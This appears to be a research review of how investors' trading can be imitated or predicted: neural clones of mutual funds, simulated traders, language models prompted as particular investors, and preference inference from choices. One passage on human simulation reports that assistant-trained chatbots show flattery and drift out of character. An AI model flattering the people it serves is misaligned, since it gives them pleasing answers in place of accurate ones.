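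Funds whose trades are more predictable tend to earn lower returns. The link is statistically clear but too weak to predict any one fund's returns well. In a regression that also accounts for how far each fund's portfolio departs from its benchmark index, a fund whose trades are 10 percentage points more predictable earns about 0.1 percentage points less over the following four quarters. Predictability alone explains about 0.5% of the variation in funds' returns.

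In a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), Cohen argues that investors shouldn't pay high fees for decisions that an algorithm can anticipate, and that managers' real skill lies in the rest. He accepts that some predictable trades are necessary, such as those that raise cash or control risk.

One of Reuter's objections to this reading is that the networks predict only the direction of a trade. A fund with a million shares of a company could buy 10,000 more or another million, early in the quarter or late, and the label would be "buy" in each case. A clone that got every label right could still end up with a very different portfolio and returns. As Reuter put it, he can predict Cohen's presentation style and ability to publish well without being able to replicate either. Cohen and his co-authors plan to address the size of trades in later work, according to Advisor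 Perspectives.

Reuter also doubts that unpredictable trades reflect more effort or skill. The theoretical part of *Mimicking Finance* comes close to assuming that they do. It divides a manager's work into routine tasks, which the network can predict, and non-routine tasks, which it can't, and treats the non-routine part as the product of effort. But a network can also fail to predict a trade because the manager acted on a whim, a client withdrew money, or the network is small and its data are poor. A better network would shrink the share of trades classed as skilled even if managers traded exactly as before.

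Flows, the money that investors add and withdraw, could explain both a fund's predictability and its returns. Reuter suggests that funds with volatile flows may trade more predictably and earn less. When investors withdraw money, a fund has to sell, which is easy to foresee, and selling under pressure can be expensive.

The paper's regression for predictability uses net flow, in which withdrawals count as negative numbers, and the coefficient is negative. Taken literally, this means that inflows make a fund less predictable and withdrawals make it more predictable, which fits Reuter's explanation quite well. The result doesn't support the paper's statement that large inflows and outflows both make funds less predictable, which would count against that explanation. The regression doesn't measure how volatile the flows are, and the regressions for returns adjust for past performance but not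 for flows. Reuter recommends looking separately at the trades that managers chose freely, since those are the ones that could show skill.

He also points out that fund companies have much better information than outside researchers, because they can ask their managers why they traded and see which orders came from client withdrawals. Adding that information to the features might show that some of the "unpredictable" 29% were routine trades.

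### The same fund over the next two years

The rolling windows test whether a fund's habits over five years continue into the next two. For most funds they largely do. The tests run from 1995 to 2023 and include the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, yet average accuracy stayed fairly close to 71%. This is some evidence that funds' habits persist when the market changes, at least when the network has recent data. But successive windows share 27 of their 28 quarters, so the thousands of windows provide far fewer independent tests.

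The test can't show how well a clone would predict a fund it has never seen, because each network trains on the fund it later predicts. Cohen and colleagues also excluded any fund with less than seven years of data, so the sample lacks new funds and funds that soon closed, which may well behave less regularly. The networks model funds rather than individual managers, so if a manager leaves halfway through a test period, the network still predicts from her trades. The results don't separate such cases from the others.

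A change of rules causes a similar problem. If a new tax made it expensive for funds to sell shares within a year of buying them, a network trained on earlier quarters would keep predicting the old pattern of sales until the windows contained enough data from after the change. Retraining every quarter shortens this delay, but it tests how quickly a model adapts, not whether it could have predicted the managers' response in advance. To predict that response, the model would need some representation of why managers sell.

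The clone's predictions also never affect its later inputs. If it wrongly predicts that a fund will sell a stock in March, it still receives the fund's real holdings before it predicts June. A clone that managed money unaided would have sold the stock and would start June with a different portfolio, so its errors could build up.

### Traders whose rules are known

A real manager's true policy is unknown, so researchers can check a clone against the true policy only with simulated traders, whose rules they wrote themselves. Mahfouz and colleagues tried this in 2021 with a simulated market. They trained networks on three days of orders, then compared the clones' predicted prices and sizes with the actual ones over the next two days. They concluded that prediction was possible but needed a more complex model.

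Their set-up also shows how a clone can lack the information it needs. Some of the simulated traders bought or sold by comparing the average price over the past 20 minutes with the average over the past 50. The network saw only the current list of outstanding orders, so it could not make this comparison directly. Mahfouz and colleagues give this lack of memory as one reason a similar network had trouble recognising such traders.

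Wilinski and Kanniainen (2025), in *Prospects of Imitating Trading Agents in the Stock Market*, used a larger model and a more detailed market, which Wilinski, Goel and colleagues (2025) had built for *Classifying and Clustering Trading Agents*. It has 1,590 traders in 15 groups, who all trade a single stock. Some offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. Others split large orders into small pieces. Fundamentalists buy when the price is below a value that only they know, and chartists act on recent price changes. A chartist expects the price to change by

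w × (current price − earlier price) + random noise.

If w is positive, the chartist expects a trend to continue, and if it is negative, the chartist expects it to reverse.

The largest group, the noise traders, act at random. They buy or sell with equal probability, price their limit orders at random around the current price, and cancel old orders at random times. They are a useful test because the right answer is known exactly and doesn't depend on the state of the market.

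Wilinski and Kanniainen trained a separate model for each of three kinds of trader on 1,000 simulated days and tested it on 200 more. Each model took as input the last 500 orders and cancellations in the market, along with the outstanding orders at each step. In training, they hid one detail of the trader's latest action, such as its size or direction, and the model assigned a probability to each possible value.

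On average, the predicted order sizes and the split between buying and selling closely matched the true ones, but the predicted prices were too close to the current price. The model for noise traders predicted roughly the right proportions of market orders, which trade at once, and limit orders, but far too few cancellations.

Its probabilities also varied widely from one situation to the next. A correct clone of a noise trader would give buying a 50% probability in every situation, since nothing in the market affects the trader's choice. This clone had found patterns where none existed. Wilinski and Kanniainen attribute this to a shortage of data, as even 500 orders can occur in far more combinations than a model could be trained on. If the trader had been real, an observer could easily have mistaken the same variation for a subtle response to market conditions.

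The good averages are weaker evidence than they seem. A clone that gave buying a probability of 90% on half of the occasions and 10% on the other half would also average 50%, and could be wrong every time. The same applies to the chartists. Wilinski and Kanniainen compared the clones of trend followers and trend reversers on order size and type of action, where the two groups should look alike. The groups differ in whether they buy or sell after a price rise, and testing that would require predictions for particular situations, which Wilinski and Kanniainen left to later work. They also left out timing, so the clones predict what a trader does but not when.

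When a trader's rules are known, we can also work out the best score any clone could reach. That score is 50% for predicting the direction of a noise trader's orders, so a clone with 50% accuracy has nothing left to learn. No one knows the equivalent figure for a fund manager. It could be 75%, which would mean the networks in *Mimicking Finance* have learned nearly everything they can, or 95%, which would leave them much more to learn.

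However, success with simulated traders wouldn't guarantee success with people. The traders in this market have no budget, and their past profits and losses don't affect what they do, so none of them could show a disposition effect, the tendency to sell winners and keep losers. A researcher could add a trader who does this with fixed probabilities, then check whether a clone recovers those probabilities from the orders alone.

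## Language models that simulate particular investors

In behavioural cloning, a network learns one fund's habits from a table of numbers and has no other information about how people invest. A general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots, has already been trained on a vast amount of text, including a good deal about markets and investors. A researcher can describe an investor to it, list her recent trades and ask it to predict what she will do tomorrow, without first training it on her data.

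A model's answer may be plausible for investors in general but wrong for the particular investor it simulates. He and colleagues therefore tested how closely a model matches one person's dated decisions (individual fidelity) on the 80 volunteers in their paper-trading study.

### From one person's records to a prediction

For each prediction, the model receives a written profile of the volunteer, their trades and browsing over the past seven trading days, their current holdings and a market summary. It predicts whether the volunteer will trade the next day and whether they will buy, sell or both. It also predicts up to five stocks they will buy and up to five they will sell, and writes a short explanation.

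The profile summarises the volunteer's longer history. Ordinary software first calculates figures such as the average holding time. Several AI agents then analyse one topic each, such as attitude to risk or reactions to gains and losses. A final step merges their conclusions and leaves anything without evidence as "unknown".

One profile describes a volunteer who kept about 95% of their money invested and held each position for 5.4 days on average. They held losing positions 1.21 times as long as winning ones, a hint of the disposition effect. They had researched 131 securities, mostly by checking prices. Their objectives, experience and stated tolerance for risk were unknown, so the model had almost no direct evidence of what the volunteer intended, despite a detailed record of their habits.

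By the close on 11 August 2026, this volunteer had traded seven days in a row, making 31 purchases and 42 sales, and had viewed the security RKLX 36 times that week. The model predicted that they would both buy and sell on 12 August, and put RKLX first on both lists. Since they held no RKLX at the close, they would have to buy it before selling it. The model's explanation included the volunteer's run of trading days and repeated trades in RKLX, and the observation that the records contained no exit rule or reason for trading. The persistence baseline would also have predicted a trade, only because the volunteer had traded on 11 August.

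### Whether a person trades

He and colleagues tested seven language models on 1,239 days. The most accurate, GPT-5.6-Sol, correctly predicted whether a volunteer would trade on 79.18% of those days. The persistence baseline was right on eight more days. The table shows three of the models and two baselines, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Predictor | Trading days it caught, out of 307 | False alarms on 932 quiet days | Accuracy |
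|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 107 | 58 | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 182 | 147 | 78.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 235 | 317 | 68.6% |
| Persistence baseline | 159 | 102 | 79.8% |
| Always "no trade" | 0 | 0 | 75.2% |

Trades occurred on only a quarter of the days, so accuracy favours models that rarely predict them. Predicting a trade improves expected accuracy only if a trade is more likely than not. GPT-5.6-Sol missed 200 of the 307 days with trades and still had the highest accuracy of any model. Gemini-3-Flash caught more than twice as many of those days as GPT-5.6-Sol, but its false alarms made it less accurate than a rule that never predicts a trade. A broker that wanted to warn clients before a rash trade might reasonably prefer Gemini-3-Flash.

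Other measures give trading days more weight. The F1 score combines precision, the share of predicted trades that happened, with recall, the share of actual trades that the model predicted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for quiet days. The persistence baseline scores 71.45% and the best model, GPT-5.6-Luna, scores 71.23%. Averaging the share of trading days and the share of quiet days that each predictor got right puts GPT-5.6-Luna slightly ahead, at 71.8% to 70.4%. These differences are too small to mean much with 80 people, and He and colleagues found no reliable improvement over the baseline from any model, even though every model had the volunteer's recent trades and could have applied the persistence rule itself.

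### What they buy and sell

Volunteers bought without selling on 109 of the 307 trading days, sold without buying on 71, and did both on 127. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, classified 129 days correctly (42.02%). Always answering "both" would get 127 right (41.37%).

This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because the baseline assumes that the volunteer traded, whereas a model that predicts no trading is automatically wrong. Gemini-3-Flash correctly predicted that the volunteer would trade on 235 days, and it gave the right answer on about 55% of them. Some of those days were probably easy, because a volunteer who buys and sells almost every day is likely to do both again the next day. Gemini-3-Flash recognised 83 of the 127 days with both purchases and sales, but only three of the 71 days with sales alone, and no model recognised more than six of the latter. The investor who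 sells her shares at $120 to pay a deposit on a flat would belong to this sales-only group.

Predicting which stocks people trade was also hard. On days when volunteers bought something, the best model's list included at least one of their purchases 40.7% of the time. For sales the figure was 42.9%, although the researchers' candidates included at least one of the stocks sold on 92% of selling days. The gap arose partly because the model predicted no sale on some of those days.

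He and colleagues do not compare the stock lists with a simple rule, such as naming the stocks the volunteer traded most recently. Without that comparison, it's hard to judge how good 42.9% is. The volunteer in the example held ten securities. If we knew they would sell exactly one, five of the ten picked at random would include it half the time.

He and colleagues also simulated how a volunteer's portfolio would have performed if the model's predictions had replaced the volunteer's own trades. They describe two volunteers whose trading days the model predicted about equally well, with macro-F1 scores of 0.65 and 0.63. The first volunteer earned 1.7%, and the simulated portfolio earned 3.5%. The second earned 11.0%, but the simulated portfolio lost 8.4%. These two examples don't show how common such gaps are. The simulation also sized each trade using the volunteer's whole record, including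 days after the trade.

### Removing information and rating explanations

A model could predict a person's actions well without reaching its predictions the way the person decides. *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier report on the same 1,239 days, therefore distinguishes outcome fidelity (getting the action right) from decision-process fidelity (recovering how the person decides). One way to study the process is to remove part of the input and see how the predictions change.

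He and colleagues removed parts of the input to GPT-5.6-Sol. Without the volunteers' recent trades, the model's accuracy at predicting whether they would trade fell by 23.49 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.65 to 33.00). Removing the profile, holdings, browsing or market summary reduced accuracy by at most 1.40 points. The model therefore predicts whether people will trade mostly from whether they have traded recently.

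The drop in accuracy overstates how much information the recent trades contain. If the days in this test were like the rest, accuracy fell to about 56%, whereas always predicting "no trade" would have given 75%, a loss of only about four points. Without the recent trades, GPT-5.6-Sol must therefore have predicted many trades that never happened. The test measures both how useful the recent trades were and how poorly this model handles missing input.

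The choice of stocks seems to depend on more of the input. Removing the profile changed 60.4% of the stock lists, but only 6.7% of the predictions about whether the volunteer would trade. Removing the holdings, browsing or market summary changed 57–59% of the lists. These figures are suspiciously similar, and some of the changes may be random. A reordered list counts as changed, and a language model often gives a slightly different answer when asked the same question twice. The published results include no repeat run with the full input, which would measure this random variation.

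Even a cleaner test would show what the model relied on, not what the volunteer relied on. A run of trading days can help the model predict another trade whether the run reflects a habit, one large purchase or a person who trades a lot.

The volunteers' ratings are the most direct evidence on intent. Each of the 80 volunteers rated one of GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations from 1 to 5, first for how well it matched their usual strategy and then for how well it matched their reasons for the specific decision. The average rating for strategy was 3.40, and 45 volunteers gave a 4 or 5. The average for the reasons behind the decision was 2.43. Only 12 volunteers gave a 4, nobody gave a 5, and half gave a 1 or 2.

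In one of the best cases, a volunteer had bought and sold the same security within a single session four times. The explanation described this pattern and scored 5 for strategy, but 4 for the decision because the records contained no sign of what would prompt the next purchase. In one of the worst, a volunteer had held steady and kept checking prices. The model described this as a deliberate strategy of waiting, and the volunteer rated the explanation 1. The volunteer may have been undecided or just curious.

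The strategy score may be somewhat inflated, because many active traders could give a 3 or 4 to a description broad enough to fit most of them. Asking volunteers to rate explanations written about someone else would show how much of the score reflects knowledge of the individual. People may also misremember their own reasons or make them sound neater than they were, so a low score for the decision doesn't always mean the model's explanation was wrong.

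He et al. call the study a pilot. They scored an average of about 15 days per volunteer, with trades on only four of those days, which is too few to judge how well a model simulates any one person. Because the money was virtual, the study also does not show how well the models would predict someone with savings at stake.

### Resembling a group

GPT-5.6-Luna predicted trades on 26.6% of days, close to the real rate of 24.8%, but it identified only 59% of the days on which volunteers traded. It matched the group more closely than the individuals in it. Picking a quarter of the days at random would match the overall rate even better but identify only a quarter of the trading days.

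Someone who studies markets may only need simulated traders to behave like real ones as a group. Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, built a market of 1,000 simulated traders. For some of them, a language model decided whether to buy or sell, and fixed rules set the price and size of each order. As in real markets, shares close to their all-time high tended to earn lower returns afterwards. This pattern didn't appear when all the traders followed conventional rules. None of the simulated traders represents a real person, so the result isn't evidence that language models can simulate particular investors accurately.

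Another way to test a simulated group is to give its members different traits and check whether they behave accordingly. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 32 agents that traded five US stocks using 2024 data. Each agent followed either a technical style, based on past prices and volumes, or a fundamental style, based on company accounts, and could switch every ten trading days. Prompts gave each of four traits to half of the agents. Loss-averse agents, for example, should be reluctant to switch after bad results, and herding agents should switch to the more popular style.

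The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen agent with a trait scored higher on the matching measure than one without it. A trait with no effect would give 50%.

| Trait | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini | DeepSeek | Qwen | Rule-based traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 84% | 79% | 76% | 79% | 78% |
| Herding | 55% | 54% | 55% | 68% | 81% |
| Envy of the other style's profits | 68% | 59% | 51% | 51% | 93% |
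| Sensitivity to mispricing | 61% | 48% | 47% | 51% | 72% |

Loss aversion had a clear effect in all four language models. Herding had a statistically significant effect only in Qwen, and envy only in GPT-4o-mini, both with a p-value of 0.04. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 16 tests, so neither is strong evidence. Traders with simple hand-written rules passed all four tests, which suggests the measures can detect these traits when they are present.

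The result for loss aversion also needs some care, because the measure counts any fall in an agent's returns from one ten-day period to the next. An agent that earns 5%, then 3%, and keeps its style adds to the score without having lost money. More importantly, Li and colleagues compared the agents with financial theory, not with people. Their results show whether prompting a model with a trait changes its behaviour in the expected direction, but real investors may not switch styles in this way.

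### Language models in experiments designed for people

Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, compared language models with people by repeating a 2009 experiment whose participants were financial professionals. The experiment studied herding, which is when traders ignore their own information and follow the crowd. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader gets a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70% of the time. The traders also see the price and the earlier trades, and decide what they would do with each possible signal.

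In one version of the experiment, the price reacts too little to earlier trades, so following the crowd is sometimes the most profitable choice. The professionals herded in about 6% of their decisions. The four language models never did, and followed their own signal 97.4% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the professionals.

The models' written reasoning helps explain the difference. In one round, the earlier traders had made four purchases and one sale, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, so it would have sold on blue. These values use only the accuracy of its own signal. If each earlier trade reflects a signal, three more purchases than sales make the high value more likely by odds of

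(0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1.

A blue signal reduces the odds to about 5.4 to 1, which makes the asset worth about 84 on average. Hansen and Lee's exact figure is 83, because a few of the earlier trades may be random. Buying at 62 is therefore right with either signal.

Hansen and Lee also changed the colours of the signals. The models followed their signals 98.5% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad, but only 50.8% of the time when the colours were reversed, almost exactly as often as the professionals. With the reversed colours, however, the models bought on bad news or sold on good news in 25% of their decisions, an error the professionals made 0.5% of the time. A researcher who checked only how often the models followed their signals would therefore think they were a good substitute for people.

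In experiments on price bubbles, how closely language models resemble human traders depends on the model. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran markets in which a share was always worth 14. The average price typically differed from that value by about 21 in nineteen markets with human traders, and by between about 1 and 5 in markets run by six older language models. The researchers advised against using language models to stand in for people.

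*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) found much more variety among 15 models. In the experiment, six participants repeatedly forecast the price of an asset with a fundamental value of 60, and their average forecast determined its actual price. Human participants produced bubbles in five of six markets. Five of the models also produced bubbles, three kept the price at or very near 60, and seven avoided bubbles but mostly made biased forecasts.

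One model, Qwen3-14B, produced bubbles of roughly human size, with an average peak of about 920 compared with 790 for people. But its bubbles grew faster and shrank more slowly, taking about seven periods to build and nearly nine to fall by half, compared with about 16 and three for human bubbles. Qwen3-14B's bubbles disappeared when Saxena and colleagues switched off its step-by-step reasoning. The models' behaviour also depended on the other traders in the market. GPT-5 Mini forecast prices close to 60 when it traded with copies of itself, but followed the trend when it traded with five copies of Qwen3-14B.

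Studies disagree even about the disposition effect. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found a strong effect among agents based on 14 models. In their market, as in Henning and colleagues' experiment, the share is always worth 14. An agent could therefore show the effect just by selling when the price is above 14 and holding when it is below, without being averse to losses. Garcia (2026), in *Too Smart to be Human*, found no disposition effect in a simulated year of trading, and his agents tended to cut their losses.

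Garcia also found that a burst of attention to a stock reduced the agents' purchases by 45%, whereas people usually buy more of the stocks that attract their attention. However, trading costs seem to have risen along with the burst, and agents often gave these costs as a reason for not buying, so they may explain part of the drop.

Ouyang and Sui also found that their agents' trades closely followed the agents' stated expectations, while the Vanguard clients surveyed by Giglio and colleagues acted on theirs only weakly. Even a model given an investor's exact expectations could therefore predict too many trades, because it lacks her inertia.

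### Limits of describing a person in a prompt

Adding more detail about the person does not seem to help much. Hansen and Lee tried several personas in a version of their experiment where herding is never profitable. The professionals had followed their own signals 45.7% of the time, and the models without a persona 61.0%. Telling the models to act as a human raised their rate to 89.7%, further from that of the professionals. With a persona based on the participants' characteristics, the rate was 59.4%, and the models still did not herd.

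Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that richer descriptions made simulated people behave more alike. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that simulators with access to users' real histories also blurred the differences between users, and overestimated by 40–60% how often people engaged with what they saw. In the paper-trading study, Gemini-3-Flash overestimated activity too, predicting 552 trading days when there were 307, but GPT-5.6-Sol underestimated it, predicting 165.

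One likely cause is that developers train chatbots to be helpful assistants, whose habits differ from an ordinary person's. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) lists among these habits flattery, a narrow range of responses and drifting out of character in long conversations. It cites evidence that models without this training imitate people more faithfully.

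Researchers can also train a model to imitate people. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its output is indistinguishable from that of a particular real user. Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, similarly imitates people in general. He and colleagues only prompted their models, so their results don't show how well a language model trained on each volunteer's own trades would do.

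## Inferring preferences from choices

Some methods predict an investor's trades by assuming that her choices serve a goal. The analyst infers which goal best explains her record, then predicts her next choice by calculating what would best serve that goal. Inverse optimisation does this for choices such as the make-up of a portfolio on a given date. Inverse reinforcement learning does it for sequences of actions, where each action affects what the person can do later. Behavioural clones and prompted language models, by contrast, can predict a trade without estimating what the investor wants.

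### A choice between two stocks

Suppose an investor repeatedly chooses between two stocks. Stock A has a mean return of 1 and a variance of 1. Stock B has a mean return of 0.5 and a variance of 0, so its return is certain. She chooses A 27% of the time.

The analyst begins by assuming a form for her utility:

utility = mean − L × variance,

where L measures how much she dislikes risk. Stock A is then worth 1 − L to her, and stock B is worth 0.5.

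The next step is to assume a rule that connects utility to choice. An investor who always took the better option would pick the same stock every time, which this one doesn't. Most researchers therefore use the logit choice rule, under which people pick better options more often but not always:

probability of A = exp(U_A / σ) / [exp(U_A / σ) + exp(U_B / σ)].

U_A and U_B are the utilities of the two stocks, and the noise scale σ sets how strongly her choices respond to the difference between them. She almost always picks the stock with the higher utility when σ is close to 0, and chooses almost at random when σ is very large.

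The analyst then fits L to the record. The logit rule implies that

log(share of A / share of B) = (U_A − U_B) / σ = (0.5 − L) / σ.

The left side is log(0.27 / 0.73), which is about −1. If σ is 1, L must be about 1.5.

Finally, the analyst predicts her choices in new conditions by using the fitted L in the formula. If A's variance halves, A is worth 1 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is closer to B's 0.5, and the rule predicts that she will choose A 44% of the time. A clone trained on the same record has data on only one version of stock A, which contain no information about how she responds to variance, so its best estimate would still be 27%.

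However, the 44% depends on σ, which the analyst only assumed was 1. Other values fit the record equally well.

| Assumed noise scale σ | Fitted L | Share of A in the record | Predicted share of A if its variance halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% | 44% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 27% | 41% |

She may dislike risk mildly and choose carefully, or dislike it strongly and choose carelessly. Her choices under varied conditions can show which. If the analyst also sees what she does after the variance halves, there are two equations for the two unknowns, σ and L, and a 50% share of A would mean that σ is 0.5 and L is 1. But it takes a few hundred choices to tell 50% from 44% with any confidence. The method also relies on the formula giving the mean return a weight of exactly 1, which sets the units for everything else. Other ambiguities remain however much data the analyst has.

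Researchers disagree about what the noise represents. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists usually attribute it to reasons the person knows and the analyst doesn't, while computer scientists treat it as randomness in the behaviour itself. An investor who sells because she needs a deposit for a flat fits the economists' account. But the economists' standard model also assumes these hidden reasons are independent from one decision to the next, which would be wrong if she needed cash for months.

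### Why a preference could transfer

A policy combines what a person wants with what her circumstances allow. If her circumstances change but her preferences don't, an analyst who has estimated those preferences separately can work out her new policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has hardly varied. Past purchases at one tax rate can't show directly how people would respond to another. Economists therefore estimated Danish buyers' preferences from their choices under the existing tax, then calculated what they would do under different ones.

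The same reasoning would apply to a new tax on shares sold within a year of purchase. If the investor cares about her money after tax, the fitted utility implies she will often wait until the year is up. But if she sells out of habit and ignores the tax, a clone's unchanged prediction will be right and the one recalculated from the utility will be wrong. The fitted utility therefore transfers only if she weighs up her options again and the formula includes whatever has changed.

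There is some direct evidence that inferring preferences from choices can work. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, neither about trading, in which a model fitted only to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and plan their days, argues that accuracy on unseen trips shows only that a model predicts well on the same roads. To check whether the model has recovered travellers' preferences, researchers need to test it on an intervention, such as a new toll, or on data from simulated travellers whose preferences they set themselves.

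### Risk aversion from a portfolio

An investor who divides her money among several assets reveals more than one who picks a single stock, because the proportions matter too. Cha, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data*, assume that she chooses the portfolio with the highest value of

expected return − (θ / 2) × variance − trading costs,

where θ measures her aversion to risk. For each trial value of θ, they calculate the best portfolio on each date and its squared distance from the one she held. The estimate is the value with the smallest total distance.

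With only cash and one risky fund, and no trading costs, this again gives Merton's formula, in which the best share to put in the fund is its expected return above cash divided by the product of θ and its variance. Suppose an investor has 60% of her money in a fund with an expected return 6 percentage points above cash and a variance of 0.04 (a volatility of 20%). Her θ is then 0.06 / (0.6 × 0.04), or 2.5. *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a survey of the field, suggests that automated advisers could use such estimates to tailor portfolios to their clients.

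Cha and colleagues prove that the method can find a unique answer if expected returns and risks vary enough over time and the analyst fixes a scale. The method can't separate the costs of two assets that always have the same expected return and risk. In tests on simulated investors, it accurately recovered their sensitivity to trading costs but only partly recovered the penalty they placed on companies with poor environmental and social records.

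Real investors rarely hold the portfolio that the formula recommends. Capponi and Zhang (2020), in *Risk Preferences and Efficiency of Household Portfolios*, studied 37,108 households with accounts at a large US discount broker between 1991 and 1996. Most took more risk than their expected return required. Capponi and Zhang therefore replaced each portfolio with the nearest efficient mix of cash and the whole market, and calculated θ from that mix.

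Capponi and Zhang found that wealthier and more financially literate investors were more averse to risk, and suggest that this is because these investors diversify better. Suppose the market offers 0.4 points of extra return for each point of volatility, and two investors both expect to earn 6 points more than cash. One holds a broad fund with a volatility of 15%, and the other holds a few stocks with a volatility of 30%. Capponi and Zhang's formula gives a risk aversion, θ, of 2.7 for the first investor and 1.4 for the second. The second investor may dislike risk just as much but not know how to reduce it. In that case, learning to diversify would change her estimated risk aversion even though her real preference stayed the same.

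Implied risk aversion also rose when the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, went up. A preference that changes with the market can't be transferred unchanged to a new market, so one response is to let θ vary. *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization* (2020) estimates a changing θ for mutual funds, and Cha and colleagues add a penalty that keeps it from jumping between dates. But to predict behaviour in new conditions, the analyst must also predict θ.

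### Sequences of trades

The investor whose shares have risen to $120 is also deciding about next month. If she keeps them, she can still sell at $130 later, or wait for a new tax year. Inverse reinforcement learning takes this into account by giving each action a value that includes its consequences:

value of an action = immediate reward + β × expected value of the situation that follows.

The discount factor β, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of the next situation depends on what she can do from there, so the analyst has to solve for all the values together. The logit rule then turns these values into choice probabilities, as it did for the two stocks.

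To fit the reward, a program starts from a guess, calculates how someone with that reward would behave, compares that behaviour with the investor's record and adjusts the guess. In a common version, the reward is a weighted sum of features such as profit, risk and tax saved. If the real investor saves more tax than the simulated one, the program raises the weight on tax. It stops when the two match on every feature.

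The program has to solve the whole planning problem again for each new guess, which takes a lot of computation. Even so, Rawat and Rust report that Google researchers inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and used the results to improve the routes that Google Maps recommends.

Solving the planning problem also requires the probabilities of what happens after each action. Analysts usually estimate these from data and assume that the person knows them, which is called rational expectations. An investor, for example, would know the true odds of a rise from $120 to $130. Most work also assumes that her way of choosing is fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that this includes studies that allow for mistakes and uncertainty. The Chinese investors studied by Feng and Seasholes became less reluctant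 to realise losses as they gained experience, so an analyst who assumes a fixed way of choosing could mistake early errors for preferences.

### Conv-FinRe

In *Conv-FinRe*, a benchmark from February 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues use inferred preferences to judge financial advice. They argue that an adviser who only predicts what clients will buy may repeat the clients' mistakes, so they compare language models' recommendations both with what people chose and with what their inferred preferences imply they should have chosen.

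Ten people filled in a questionnaire about their finances and attitude to risk, then made a series of purchases in a trading simulator. They chose among ten large US stocks, from steady ones such as Procter & Gamble to volatile ones such as Tesla, at prices from August and September 2025. Each person made 23 decisions. For each person, Wang and colleagues fitted the utility function

utility of a stock = recent return − λ × volatility − γ × drawdown,

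where volatility is measured by the variance of returns and drawdown is the largest fall from a peak. All three quantities cover the previous seven days and are standardised across the ten stocks. The choice rule is logit, and the fit includes a penalty on large values of λ and γ.

Wang and colleagues set both the noise scale and the weight on recent return to 1. The two-stock example needed only one of these restrictions. Together, they assume that everyone responds equally strongly to recent returns, so the model attributes any differences in that response to λ and γ. There is also little data. If the two-stock investor had made 23 choices and picked A six times, the 95% confidence interval for L would run from about 0.6 to 2.4, even with σ known. A choice among ten stocks carries more information than a choice between two, but here there are two numbers to estimate.

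To check the results, financial experts turned each participant's λ and γ into a short description of their tolerance for risk. Participants rated how well the description matched their own reasoning and emotions, from 0 to 9, and the average was 7.8. This is encouraging, but Wang and colleagues report no control, such as ratings of a description written for another participant. A control matters here because many people would probably accept a description like "you want growth but worry about large losses".

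The researchers then generated conversations between each person and three simulated advisers. One recommended stocks by the person's inferred utility, one by recent return, and one cautiously, using only the volatility and drawdown terms. Seven language models read these conversations, along with market data, and ranked the ten stocks at each of the 23 steps.

In the table, the utility score is 1 for a ranking that puts the stocks in exact order of inferred utility. The last three columns give the rank correlation between the model's ranking and each adviser's, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

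| Model | User's actual choice ranked first | Utility score | Correlation with utility | Correlation with recent return | Correlation with caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XuanYuan3-70B | 54% | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50% | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36% | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
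| Qwen3-235B | 30% | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Random ranking | 10% | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

XuanYuan3, a model trained on financial text, was best at matching people's choices. Llama was best at matching their inferred utility, but put the chosen stock first only 36% of the time. Wang and colleagues see a tension between giving good advice and imitating the client. With the conversation history added to the input, XuanYuan3 and Qwen2.5 matched the inferred utility less closely, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to noisy behaviour.

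XuanYuan3's performance could have simpler explanations. The history includes the person's earlier purchases, so XuanYuan3 could have done well by ranking the last purchase first. Wang and colleagues do not report a persistence baseline, which would show how well that strategy does. The history also includes earlier recommendations from the adviser that uses the inferred utility, and a model could imitate those without inferring the client's preferences.

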